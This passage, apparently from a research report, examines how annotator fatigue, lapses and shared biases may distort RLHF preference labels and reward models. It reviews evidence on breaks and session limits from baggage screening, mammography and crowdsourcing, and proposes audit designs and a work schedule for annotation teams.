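Preference annotation differs from screening work mainly in having no rare target. A radiologist may read mammograms for an hour without seeing a cancer, but an annotator has to give an answer for every pair of replies. The table shows which earlier findings seem likely to apply.

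| Finding from other jobs | Does it apply to preference annotation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People miss more rare targets | Mostly no | Every pair needs a choice, although a factual error hidden in a good reply is a kind of rare target |
| The criterion becomes stricter | Not when choosing between two replies | It could still affect an "about the same" option or a label such as "harmful" |
| Lapses become more common | Probably | An annotator can click without reading, and nobody will know |
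| People work faster and search less | Probably | Replies are long, and annotators often set their own pace |
| People fall back on a default | Unclear | Neither reply is an obvious default, and the evidence is mixed even in jobs that have one |
| Night work and lost sleep impair attention | Probably, for people who work at night | The cause is the person's sleep and body clock, not the type of item |

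Preference annotation also involves a lot of reading. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to judge ten pairs of replies each. A prompt and its two replies averaged 356 words, even though the researchers had left out the longest tenth. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 pairs a week as an example of an annotator's workload. At 240 words a minute, reading 1,000 pairs of that average length would take about 25 hours a week.

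People often chose a reply before finishing both. They mostly skipped words near the end, and they skipped more of the reply they rejected. Stopping early may be sensible, because a bad reply can be obvious from its first sentence. De Langis and colleagues found that people who read less didn't disagree more often, but two annotators who both stop early can agree and both miss a mistake in the last line.

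When mammogram readers in England sped up, there was no detectable drop in the number of cancers they found. But the end of a chatbot reply may matter more than the end of a mammogram search, because that is where a calculation gives its answer. The reading study can't show whether people skip more as they tire, because it had only ten pairs per person.

Survey researchers have more data on repeated choices. In a *conjoint* survey, people choose between two products or political candidates whose features vary at random, then repeat this with new pairs. If people began to answer at random, the features would predict their choices less well. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, found no clear trend of this kind, according to *Seasonality Effects on Consumers Preferences Over Quality Attributes of Different Beef Products* (2019). *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses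 in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment with up to 30 choices per person, instead of the usual 5 to 10. A candidate's party and education influenced people about as much in the thirtieth choice as in the second. However, 30 choices between short lists of features take far less reading than a day of comparing chatbot replies.

### Random answers

Liu and colleagues mention exhaustion as one reason for poor labels, and they model poor labels as lapses. An annotator attends to some pairs and in effect tosses a coin on the rest. Let λ be the share of coin tosses and p the share of attentive annotators who prefer reply A. Then:

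observed share for A = (1 − λ)p + λ/2

Suppose 100 people label a pair, 75% of attentive annotators prefer A, and 20% of the people guess at random (λ = 0.20). Of the 80 who pay attention, 60 choose A. Of the 20 who guess, 10 choose A. The observed share for A is therefore 70% instead of 75%.

A reward model usually learns the difference between two replies as a *log-odds gap*, ln[p/(1 − p)]. For this pair the gap should be 1.10, but the labels give 0.85. Collecting more labels reduces the standard error of the observed share, from about 4.6 percentage points with 100 labels to about 0.5 with 10,000, but it doesn't correct the gap, because the estimate still centres on 70%.

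Lapses shrink the strongest preferences most, as the table shows.

| Attentive annotators who prefer A | Gap with no lapses | Gap with 10% lapses | Gap with 20% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.25 | 1.82 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.77 | 2.11 |

With 20% lapses, the observed share cannot exceed 90%, which caps the gap at about 2.2. This could matter for safety. If one reply contains dangerous instructions and almost every attentive annotator rejects it, the labels will understate how bad it is.

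Lapses of this kind pull each split towards 50–50 but don't change which reply wins. They do more damage if they are more common on some kinds of pair than on others. For example, if annotators mostly stop paying attention when replies are long, the reward model will learn too little about what makes a long reply good.

A developer who knew the lapse rate could reverse the shrinkage. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, derive a correction for surveys in which some recorded answers are the opposite of what people prefer. A coin toss gives the wrong answer half the time, so with coin-toss lapses their correction becomes:

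p = (observed share − λ/2) / (1 − λ)

In the example, (0.70 − 0.10)/0.80 gives back 0.75. But dividing by 0.80 also magnifies chance errors, so the developer would need about 1.6 times as many labels to get the same precision.

The size of the problem depends on how much lapses increase. In the 12-minute number-monitoring experiment described earlier, the estimated lapse rate rose from about 5% to 7%. In the example above, that rise would reduce the gap only from 1.03 to 1.01. Tiredness would have to cause many more lapses than this to have much effect on a reward model.

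### A shared lean towards one kind of reply

Tired annotators may not answer at random. Suppose they all become more likely to choose whichever reply is easier to read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a simple model for any such change. Let p₀ be the share of annotators who would prefer the easier reply when fresh, f the share of labels that come from tired annotators, and δ the amount by which tiredness raises their chance of choosing it. Then:

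observed share for the easier reply = p₀ + fδ

If the two replies are equally good, p₀ is 0.50. With f at 0.20 and δ at 0.15, the observed share is 0.53, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.12 where there should be none. Buying more labels only brings the average closer to 53%, because averaging cancels errors that go in different directions and these go the same way.

A bias shared by tired annotators can also reverse a preference. If fresh annotators favour the harder reply by 52% to 48%, a three-point shift would make tired annotators favour the easier one by 51% to 49%.

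Training can then magnify a small gap, even though developers penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, an extra gap of Δr multiplies the odds of one reply over the other by e^(Δr/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If Δr is 0.12 and β is 0.1, the odds rise 3.3-fold, so two replies that the model would otherwise have given equally often would appear in a ratio of about 77 to 23. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the values of f and δ only as illustrations, and the real values are unknown.

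A developer can neutralise some habits in advance. If tired annotators tend to click on the left-hand reply, showing each reply on a random side makes that habit add random noise instead of a consistent bias. This doesn't work for a preference for short, confident or flattering replies, because a reply keeps those qualities on either side.

The usual quality checks may also miss a shared lean, because annotators who all lean the same way still agree with each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that testing a reward model on fresh labels from the same workforce would not reveal the problem either, because the test labels contain the same lean.

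Tired annotators could favor either shorter or longer replies. A shorter reply takes less effort to read, but annotators who only skim may assume the longer reply is more thorough.

### Correlated errors

Working conditions can also change from week to week. If a deadline leaves a whole team short of sleep, its labels that week will share some of their errors, and the average becomes less precise. When the errors in any two labels have a correlation of ρ, n labels are worth only as much as this many independent ones:

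n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With a ρ of just 0.01, 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. Collecting 10,000 labels raises that number only to 99, and it can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 100, because averaging cancels each person's private errors but not the errors they share.

Dividing the work among more teams reduces the effect of errors that teammates share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 annotators in teams of 200, each providing one label, with errors correlated at 0.1 within each team. Those labels are worth about 48 independent ones. By the same formula, teams of ten would raise the figure to about 526, provided errors were unrelated across teams. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF annotators.

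Smaller teams wouldn't remove a bias that all the teams share. The correlation ρ makes an estimate less certain, but the shared bias moves it in a particular direction by fδ, whatever the value of ρ.

### The rater state shift hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on a change that lasts longer than an afternoon's tiredness. They propose, as a hypothesis to test, that months of strain could cause a rater state shift in preference annotators. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety raters, whose distress doesn't by itself show that their labels changed.

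The strain could affect preference data if people move between safety labelling and preference annotation, or if the preference tasks include prompts about abuse or self-harm. Public sources don't show how often the same people do both jobs.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained annotators to favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation before any practical advice. They make five predictions:

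- Annotators' preference for unconditional validation grows with their total exposure to distressing content.
- AI models trained on such preferences show this style when users mention trauma or loneliness, but hardly at all when users ask neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of annotators, working under different conditions, differ most on emotional prompts.
- When users are in distress, affected models offer more validation relative to practical advice.
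- When users express suicidal thoughts, for example, affected models lean towards emotional support over a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction is about the annotators, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four concern what models write, which could have other causes. Deliberately training a chatbot to comfort people in distress might produce the same pattern. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this and say the pattern alone couldn't show that the annotators' condition was responsible.

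The direction of the shift is also uncertain. A strained annotator might value comfort more, but a desensitised one might grow impatient with emotional replies. The second effect would still be a shift in rater state, but it would contradict the first prediction.

Their planned pilot study would compare three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model, from successive stages of training. It could show whether the proposed measures of writing style work, but not whether tired or distressed people influenced a model, because GPT-4o, another AI model, rated the newly generated comparisons used in the preference-training stage.

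### Inconsistency before anyone is tired

Annotators often contradict themselves even in short sessions, so some inconsistency late in the day doesn't prove that they are tired. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared replies to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The table compares this with other studies.

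| Study | What people judged | Time between judgments | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which reply was better | Three days | 68% |
| Clayton and colleagues, eight surveys | Which candidate, policy or other option they preferred | Moments | 73% to 81% |
| Clayton and colleagues, separate survey | Which candidate they preferred | About a week | 79.5% |

The 68% figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 77% if the comparisons are treated as independent, and the true uncertainty is larger because ten people made all of them. People could also answer "about the same", so some of the other 32% may have changed to a tie rather than reversed. Agreement was 74% when the person had first called a reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it only "slightly better". That difference makes sense, but with so few comparisons it could be chance.

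Clayton and colleagues' surveys suggest that much of the inconsistency doesn't depend on a long delay. People contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time after only a few other questions, even though they had passed an attention check. The same article reports 87% to 97% agreement between answers given a week apart to simpler questions, such as which party people preferred. Choices that involve several trade-offs may be less stable.

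Opinions are also less stable on controversial questions. In one part of *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), only 5 of 52 people answered each repeated moral scenario the same way every time. On the controversial scenarios, individuals' stability ranged from 50% to 100%.

A low agreement rate can't be converted directly into a lapse rate, because an attentive person can also change their mind about two replies of similar quality. If people's underlying preferences never changed and they lapsed on 20% of showings, choosing at random, they would give the same answer both times in 82% of cases. (The formula in Liu and colleagues gives 90%, because it doesn't allow for independent lapses on the two showings.) Lapses alone would produce 77% agreement if people chose at random on about 27% of showings.

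Ratings of single replies are unstable too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored AI replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two very similar exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases (20%). They also report an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683, which is hard to reconcile with the 20% figure because those 136 cases would have to differ by almost 60 points on average.

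In 44 cases, the same person scored identical exchanges differently. One person gave the same short greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. But Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the cases don't show how often people contradict themselves on identical items. The analysis also didn't test whether inconsistency grew with time on task.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The more inconsistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards leniency, and report that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

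Lapses could produce the same pattern without anyone becoming more tolerant of harm. Random ratings average about 50, so they can make a harm dataset more lenient by pulling down higher averages. If attentive people give a set of prompts an average of 80, someone who answers a fifth of them at random will average 74. People who rate nearly everything close to 100 also have little room to be inconsistent.

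### A fatigue audit

A company could test for fatigue by giving annotators some pairs twice and controlling when those pairs appear. The test needs a separate random order of pairs for each annotator and a record of every break, as does any study of annotation logs. The company should also randomize when breaks occur.

*Late* here means near the end of a long stretch without a break. The company would randomly assign each repeated pair to one of the combinations below. The second showing would be on another day, with the two replies on swapped sides. The delay should be about the same in every combination, so that forgetting or a change of opinion affects them all equally. The last column shows the expected result if agreement among fresh annotators is 77% and lapses rise from 5% just after a break to 20% late in a session.

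| First showing | Second showing | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a break | Just after a break | 77% |
| One just after a break | The other late | 73% |
| Late | Late | 69% |

Comparing the top and bottom rows shows whether people become less consistent when tired. Ordinary changes of mind lower agreement in both rows, so they don't explain the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 77% to 69%, the company would need about 480 repeated pairs in each of those two rows. If lapses rose only from 5% to 10%, it would need about 3,800 in each. Both figures are for independent pairs, so the company would need more if a few annotators supplied most of them.

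The company can test whether fatigue pushes annotators towards the same kind of reply by comparing each annotator's fresh and tired choices on the same pairs. Before collecting any data, it should state which replies it expects tired people to favour, such as shorter ones. Lapses in which annotators choose at random only move the split between shorter and longer replies towards 50–50. If fresh annotators choose the shorter reply 50% of the time and tired ones choose it 56% of the time, such lapses can't be the cause.

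Small studies have already used parts of this design. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI replies were, then rated the same pair again after a substantial delay, with the replies in the opposite order. They gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. They gave the maximum rating in 46 of 48 checks in which the two replies were identical, so they were evidently paying attention most of the time. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), people made each choice five times in random order, which made it possible to test whether later answers were less consistent.

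The audit should also include some pairs with a right answer. The company could, for instance, copy a good reply and insert a serious mistake near the beginning or the end. An annotator who has stopped paying attention will miss mistakes in both places, while one who reads only the first half will mostly miss those near the end. If annotators miss more mistakes over a session only near the end of replies, they are probably not reading to the end.

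Runs of identical answers are another warning sign. The tweets themselves could have caused some of the runs that Abdulmumin and colleagues found, but content can't explain runs in preference annotation when the two responses are randomly placed on the left and right. An attentive person's left and right choices should then look like coin tosses, with runs averaging two answers and about one run in 16 lasting five or more. Much longer runs would suggest that someone is clicking the same side out of habit.

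Expert checks are a less efficient way to find lapses than repeated pairs. Liu and colleagues calculate that for three of the four datasets they examined, an expert would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 of an annotator's labels to tell whether that person is fully attentive or often lapses, because many pairs are so close that a careful answer looks much like a random one. Detecting a change over the day would require enough checks both early and late. The expert may also have different tastes from the annotator, a problem that repeated pairs avoid.

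A company can analyse the results with a randomisation test. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* describes one for surveys, which assumes that a person would make the same choice between two options whether they saw them early or late. In the audit, an analyst would shuffle the "early" and "late" labels thousands of times, following the same rules the company used to assign them. If the shuffled data rarely show a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

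An audit within sessions wouldn't detect a shift in an annotator's state that lasts for months, because the annotator would be in the same condition at the start and end of the day. To detect one, the company would need to have annotators judge the same pairs again months later and include a comparison group working on harmless material, as in a test of content moderators. Outside researchers can rarely run these checks with existing data. Public preference datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the annotator, and they seldom include break times or repeat judgments of a pair by the same person.

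## Breaks, session limits and task rotation

In some trials, breaks have made people feel less tired or distressed, but there is much less evidence that they improve accuracy. If an audit showed that annotators became less consistent late in a session, giving them more breaks would be the obvious response, but it might not solve the problem. Employers and regulators also use many schedules that nobody has tested.

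### Short interruptions in the laboratory

The clearest benefits of breaks come from laboratory watch-keeping. A half-hour rest completely restored the performance of Mackworth's clock-watchers. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people watched a similar clock for double jumps while also pressing buttons when lights flashed. Over the session, they noticed fewer jumps and reacted more slowly to the lights, but both declines were much smaller in a group interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes. In another early experiment, people's reactions slowed during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. An interruption after 40 minutes made them faster again, and a longer interruption helped more.

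Such pauses may matter less when people set their own pace. A clock-watcher who looks away for a second can miss a jump, so they can rest safely only during an official pause, whereas an annotator can look away between two replies without missing anything. Stopping every five minutes would also be awkward in preference annotation, because a typical prompt and its two replies take about a minute and a half to read.

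### Longer sessions in baggage screening

Airport baggage screeners search X-ray images for weapons and other prohibited items. European rules normally limit their sessions to 20 minutes, and researchers have tested whether longer sessions cause them to miss more. Airports can measure missed items because their software inserts fictional threats into images of real bags and records whether the screener finds them.

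*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports the most realistic trial. The researchers randomly assigned screeners at an international airport to two groups for four months. One group of 22 could work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while a control group of 19 kept to about 20 minutes. The first group found 85.5% of the inserted threats and the control group found 85.7%.

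Screeners in the 60-minute group could stop when they felt tired, and other duties often cut their sessions short. Their sessions averaged 35 minutes, compared with 21 in the control group, so the trial didn't really compare 60 minutes with 20. The margin of error is also wide, as the published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about 5 percentage points worse with longer sessions to 4 points better.

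The software also showed screeners immediately where each inserted threat was. Feedback reduces the decrement in laboratory tasks, so longer sessions might work less well in jobs without it. Most preference annotation lacks this kind of feedback because it has no right answer.

Detection in the longer sessions fell over time only when the workload was high. Buser and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez. Among screeners who examined more than 5.4 images a minute, the share of threats found fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. At slower rates, it held steady.

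Both studies measured workload by the number of images a screener examined per minute, which depends partly on the screener. Someone who gets tired and starts to rush will examine more images per minute and may miss more threats, even if the queue of bags hasn't grown. The findings therefore don't establish that limiting the pace of work is better than limiting its duration.

Breaks also had no detectable effect on hits, false alarms or sensitivity in a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023). The 71 professional screeners worked for an hour, either continuously or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. However, those who worked without breaks reported more distress.

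Every screener took that test twice, once with threats in one-eighth of the images and once with threats in half. After the first 20 minutes, screeners became less willing to report a threat when threats were rare and more willing when they were common. Tiredness is unlikely to have caused opposite changes in the same people, so they were probably adjusting to how often threats appeared.

The exact timing of breaks may not matter much over an hour. Buser and colleagues describe an experiment by Chavaillaz and others in which novices took ten-minute breaks every 20 minutes, five-minute breaks every 20 minutes, or breaks whenever they liked. Performance was similar under all three schedules, though the experiment had no group without breaks.

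Buser and colleagues suggest extending the European limit to 30 or 40 minutes. On average, the fifteen screeners surveyed from the longer-session group said that screening became difficult after 39 minutes and that the ideal session was 32 minutes. Their answers varied by about ten minutes either way, so any single limit would be too long for some and too short for others.

### A break during two hours of reading

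Partridge, Taib and colleagues (2023), in *Take a break*, studied the effect of breaks using the same kind of breast tomosynthesis test as the blink study described earlier. Forty-five readers examined 40 cases, which took most of them nearly two hours. Twenty-one usually had a break of about eight minutes every 40 minutes, and the other 24 had none. Both groups averaged 87% accuracy. On a scale from 0% to 100%, reported fatigue averaged 33% with breaks and 44% without. Blinks lengthened detectably during the session only among readers who had no break.

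The accuracy result makes a large benefit from breaks unlikely, since the published averages imply a 95% confidence interval of only about three percentage points either way. Detection may have declined in the group without breaks, where the median reader found 100% of the cancers in the first 20 cases and 90% in the last 20, while the median with breaks stayed at 92%. But the whole test included only 19 cancers, so a ten-point fall is about one missed cancer per reader and could easily be chance (p = 0.09).

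The fatigue result is less certain than it looks because the researchers did not assign breaks at random. Readers at three hospitals had breaks, while readers at three other hospitals, mostly tested later, did not. One reader in the no-break group needed a break, so the researchers counted that reader in the break group.

The paper is also unclear about whether 33% and 44% are fatigue ratings at the end of the session or increases since the start. The group with breaks began at 32% and the group without at 24%. If the later figures are increases, the groups finished at about 65% and 68%, so breaks made little difference to how tired readers felt at the end.

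A break can also change decisions without making them better. In English breast screening, readers recalled more healthy women after a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that workplaces should let readers choose how long their sessions last instead of limiting continuous viewing time. Their records support this for experts who are free to stop, but don't measure how tired or stressed the readers felt. Reversing the reading order, the remedy tested in the CO-OPS trial, didn't improve detection either.

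### Rules on viewing time and workload

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) limits baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing, after which they must normally spend at least ten minutes away from the images. They don't have to rest during that time and can do another job at the checkpoint.

The reason for the 20-minute limit is hard to trace. Buser and colleagues believe it came from vigilance research, in which performance often falls after about 15 minutes, but they base this on a conversation with an airport security expert. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) say the limit has no clear empirical basis in how long screeners can sustain their performance. If it does come from vigilance research, regulators took a result about detecting brief signals on a monotonous display and applied it to people who search complicated images and give an answer for each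 one.

Cervical screening staff look through a microscope for abnormal cells. In 2003, National Health Service staff could do this work for up to four hours a day, with a break of at least 20 minutes after no more than two hours, according to a health minister's answer to the British Parliament recorded in Hansard, *HC Deb 25 March 2003 vol 402 cc191-2W* (2003). The guidance behind the answer allowed up to five hours where laboratories continuously monitored performance. *Cervical screening laboratory HPV testing and cytology services* (2019) has since replaced that guidance. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite breaks every 10 to 15 minutes for cervical screening, though these may be brief pauses rather than time away from the microscope.

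The United States limits the number of slides instead. Paxton (2010) writes in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* that the limit followed a 1987 newspaper report about laboratories that gave their staff an incentive to rush. Federal rules now allow at most 100 slides in an eight-hour day. Someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50, so the rule limits the pace to one slide every 4.8 minutes.

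Ann Moriarty, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed, said that regulators chose the numbers "without any scientific backing". She added that later studies found that screeners detect fewer abnormalities as their daily volume rises. A daily limit can therefore be sensible even if the figure of 100 was not based on data.

Several organisations have favoured lower limits. By 2010, California allowed 80 slides a day. In its *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012), ASCT, a professional body for laboratory staff, suggested a daily maximum of seven hours and 70 slides for computer-assisted screening and called for better evidence. The Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026) would set New York's limit at 80 gynaecological slides over at least eight hours, or six minutes each.

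Federal rules also forbid laboratories from using the 100-slide maximum as a performance target. Moriarty worried that some would do so anyway. An annotation company that sets a daily cap could make the same mistake by treating anyone who labels less than the cap as slow.

### Micro-breaks in online work

Very short breaks can keep online workers from leaving. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk one of three tasks: rating Wikipedia articles, judging whether to merge entries in a database, or identifying the subject of an image. Some workers saw a comic from time to time, some could gamble part of their earnings in a game, and others had no breaks. Each combination of task and break had 30 workers.

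The table shows how many tasks people completed compared with those who had no breaks. The ratios come from the paper's regression coefficients, on the usual assumption that these are natural logarithms of ratios.

| Task | With comics | With the game |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 4.6 times as many | 3.0 times as many |
| Merging database entries | 2.8 times as many | 1.3 times as many (could be chance) |
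| Identifying images | 1.5 times as many (could be chance) | 0.5 times as many |

Accuracy did not change significantly. Rzeszotarski and colleagues suggest that the game was a distraction in the image task, where each answer took little time or effort. In the database task, it may have been too different from the work, so that switching to it and back took effort.

These results don't show that the breaks reduced fatigue, since people may keep working because they hope to see another comic. Longer retention reduces the dropout that can distort annotation logs, but it may also make the labels worse by keeping people at work who would otherwise have left when they got tired.

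Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015) studied similar "micro-diversions" in *And Now for Something Completely Different*. *TruEyes* (Sudar, Froehlich and Alt, 2022) reports that workers in that study stayed longer and worked faster, with no change in quality. So this study too is evidence that diversions improve retention, but not that they improve labels.

Sudar and colleagues tried the reverse, making labelling the diversion. In a randomised experiment with 296 people, some played a phone game and labelled images during its pauses, in bursts of no more than 30 seconds. Their median accuracy was 80% when the labelling was optional and earned game points, and 84% when it was compulsory. People who labelled 50 images through Mechanical Turk scored 82%. Splitting up the work evidently didn't reduce accuracy much, but 50 images may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment can't show whether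 short bursts prevent fatigue.

### Rotation between tasks

Rotation gives people different work instead of a rest. It should help if they are bored, but it may not help if the new task makes the same mental demands as the old one. European baggage screeners rotate routinely. After 20 minutes of looking at images, they may search bags by hand or tell passengers how to prepare their luggage. In the four-month airport trial, both groups either changed position or took a break after each session, so the trial can't show whether changing tasks works as well as resting.

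The study of TOEFL raters has the same limitation, because its schedules treated a change of task like a break. It supports interrupting long sessions, but it does not show whether a break or a change of task works better.

Switching also takes time. *Chain Reactions*, a paper on how to order small online tasks, cites evidence that interruptions slow people down, but that long runs of tasks bore them and make them more likely to give up. It proposes ordering tasks so that switching between them takes little mental effort.

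When annotators switch tasks, much of the effort may lie in recalling a different set of guidelines. If each switch took three minutes of useful work, annotators would lose 15% of their working time by switching every 20 minutes and 2.5% by switching every two hours. The three minutes are an assumption, but a team could measure the real figure from how quickly and accurately people label the first few items after a switch.

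The task people rotate to also matters. Moving preference annotators to safety labelling for part of the day adds variety, but it exposes more people to disturbing material.

### Breaks in annotation projects

Few annotation projects publish their working hours in detail, but *BanglaMemeX* (Sakib, Mahmud et al., 2026) does. Three students labelled 3,000 Bangla-language memes over three months, in daily sessions of six to seven hours. They worked in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes, with a mandatory break of 10 to 15 minutes after each. They could skip memes that distressed them, and had an extra break of 20 to 30 minutes on days with a lot of hateful content. The researchers also spoke to each student weekly about how they were coping.

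Sakib and colleagues set a soft limit of 40 to 50 memes per person per day after the students reported, during a trial phase, that beyond that number they became less attentive and found it harder to judge sarcasm and offensiveness. The researchers did not compare the schedule with any other, so there is no way to tell whether the breaks or the limit improved the labels.

The daily limit may rarely have made a difference. Labelling a meme took about ten minutes on average, and a session of six to seven hours with these breaks left roughly four and a half to six hours for labelling. At that pace, a student would finish between 27 and 35 memes, well short of the limit.

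The students also earned a fixed amount per meme, so their compulsory breaks were unpaid. Under this kind of pay, a longer break protects people from overwork but lowers their hourly earnings. Without supervision, some would probably work through it.

What people do during a break may also affect their mood, although the trials of pleasant videos and images described earlier had mixed results.

### When a break pays for itself in data

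Since breaks reduce the number of labels, a company might want to know when better labels would make up for the loss. The calculation below is an illustration, not a study result. It assumes that people label at the same speed with or without breaks and choose at random during lapses.

A ten-minute break every hour costs a sixth of the labels. Suppose attentive annotators prefer one reply to another by 55% to 45%, a lead of five points over an even split. If annotators lapse on 20% of pairs, the lead shrinks to four points. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so the company needs (5/4)², or about 1.6, times as many. For close pairs, where λ is the lapse rate:

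information per label ∝ (1 − λ)²

With 20% lapses and no break, an hour of work is therefore worth 0.80² = 0.64 of an hour without lapses. With the break, it is worth (5/6)(1 − λ)², where λ is the lapse rate with the break. The break therefore has to reduce lapses from 20% to about 12% to make up for the lost working time, counting only its effect on the data. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

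| Lapse rate without breaks | Rate needed with 5 minutes' break per hour | Rate needed with 10 minutes' break per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | Impossible |
| 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 20% | 16% | 12% |
| 30% | 27% | 23% |

If people lapse on fewer than about 9% of pairs, even eliminating lapses wouldn't make up for the working time lost to a ten-minute break. The number-monitoring experiment described earlier found lapse rates of 5% to 7%, although it lasted just 12 minutes. Nobody has measured how much a break reduces lapses in preference annotation.

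The calculation understates the value of breaks for pairs on which almost everyone agrees, because lapses destroy more of the information in those cases. If 95% of attentive annotators prefer the same reply and the developer knows the lapse rate, reducing that rate from 20% to about 17% is enough to justify the ten minutes. Breaks would also be more valuable if tired annotators shared a bias, such as a preference for shorter replies.

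### A schedule for annotation teams

A reasonable starting point is three two-hour sessions a day, with a ten-minute break in the middle of each. An annotator who started at 09:00 would work until 11:00, then from 11:20 to 13:20 and, after lunch, from 14:20 to 16:20. That leaves five and a half hours for labelling.

Nobody has tested this complete schedule on preference annotators. In the table, "tested" means researchers compared the arrangement with alternatives in similar work, and "inferred" means it follows from less direct evidence. "Welfare" marks measures worth having for the annotators' sake, even if the labels don't improve.

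| Element | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours a day in three two-hour sessions | Tested | The most accurate and consistent TOEFL raters worked these hours |
| A ten-minute break within each session | Welfare | Breaks reduced reported fatigue or distress in two trials, without a detectable gain in accuracy |
| At least 20 minutes between sessions | Inferred | The 2003 cervical screening guidance required this after two hours, but trials haven't established the best length |
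| Freedom to stop early | Inferred | Baggage screeners and mammogram readers who coped well with long sessions could choose when to stop |
| No quota that forces people to rush | Inferred | Baggage screeners' detection fell over time only when they worked fast |
| Changes of task only between sessions | Inferred | Frequent switching wastes time |
| Daytime hours where possible | Inferred | Night work and lost sleep impair attention |
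| Paid breaks | Welfare | People paid per item otherwise lose money by resting |
| The right to skip distressing items, with extra breaks when needed | Welfare | It limits exposure to harmful material |

The break within each session is the easiest element to test. It reduces the number of labels by one in twelve, equivalent to losing five minutes of work per hour. A company could randomly choose which sessions include the break and use repeated pairs to compare how consistent people's labels are in the second hour. If people lapse on 20% of close pairs without the break, it would have to lower that rate to about 16% over the whole session for better data alone to make up for the lost labels.
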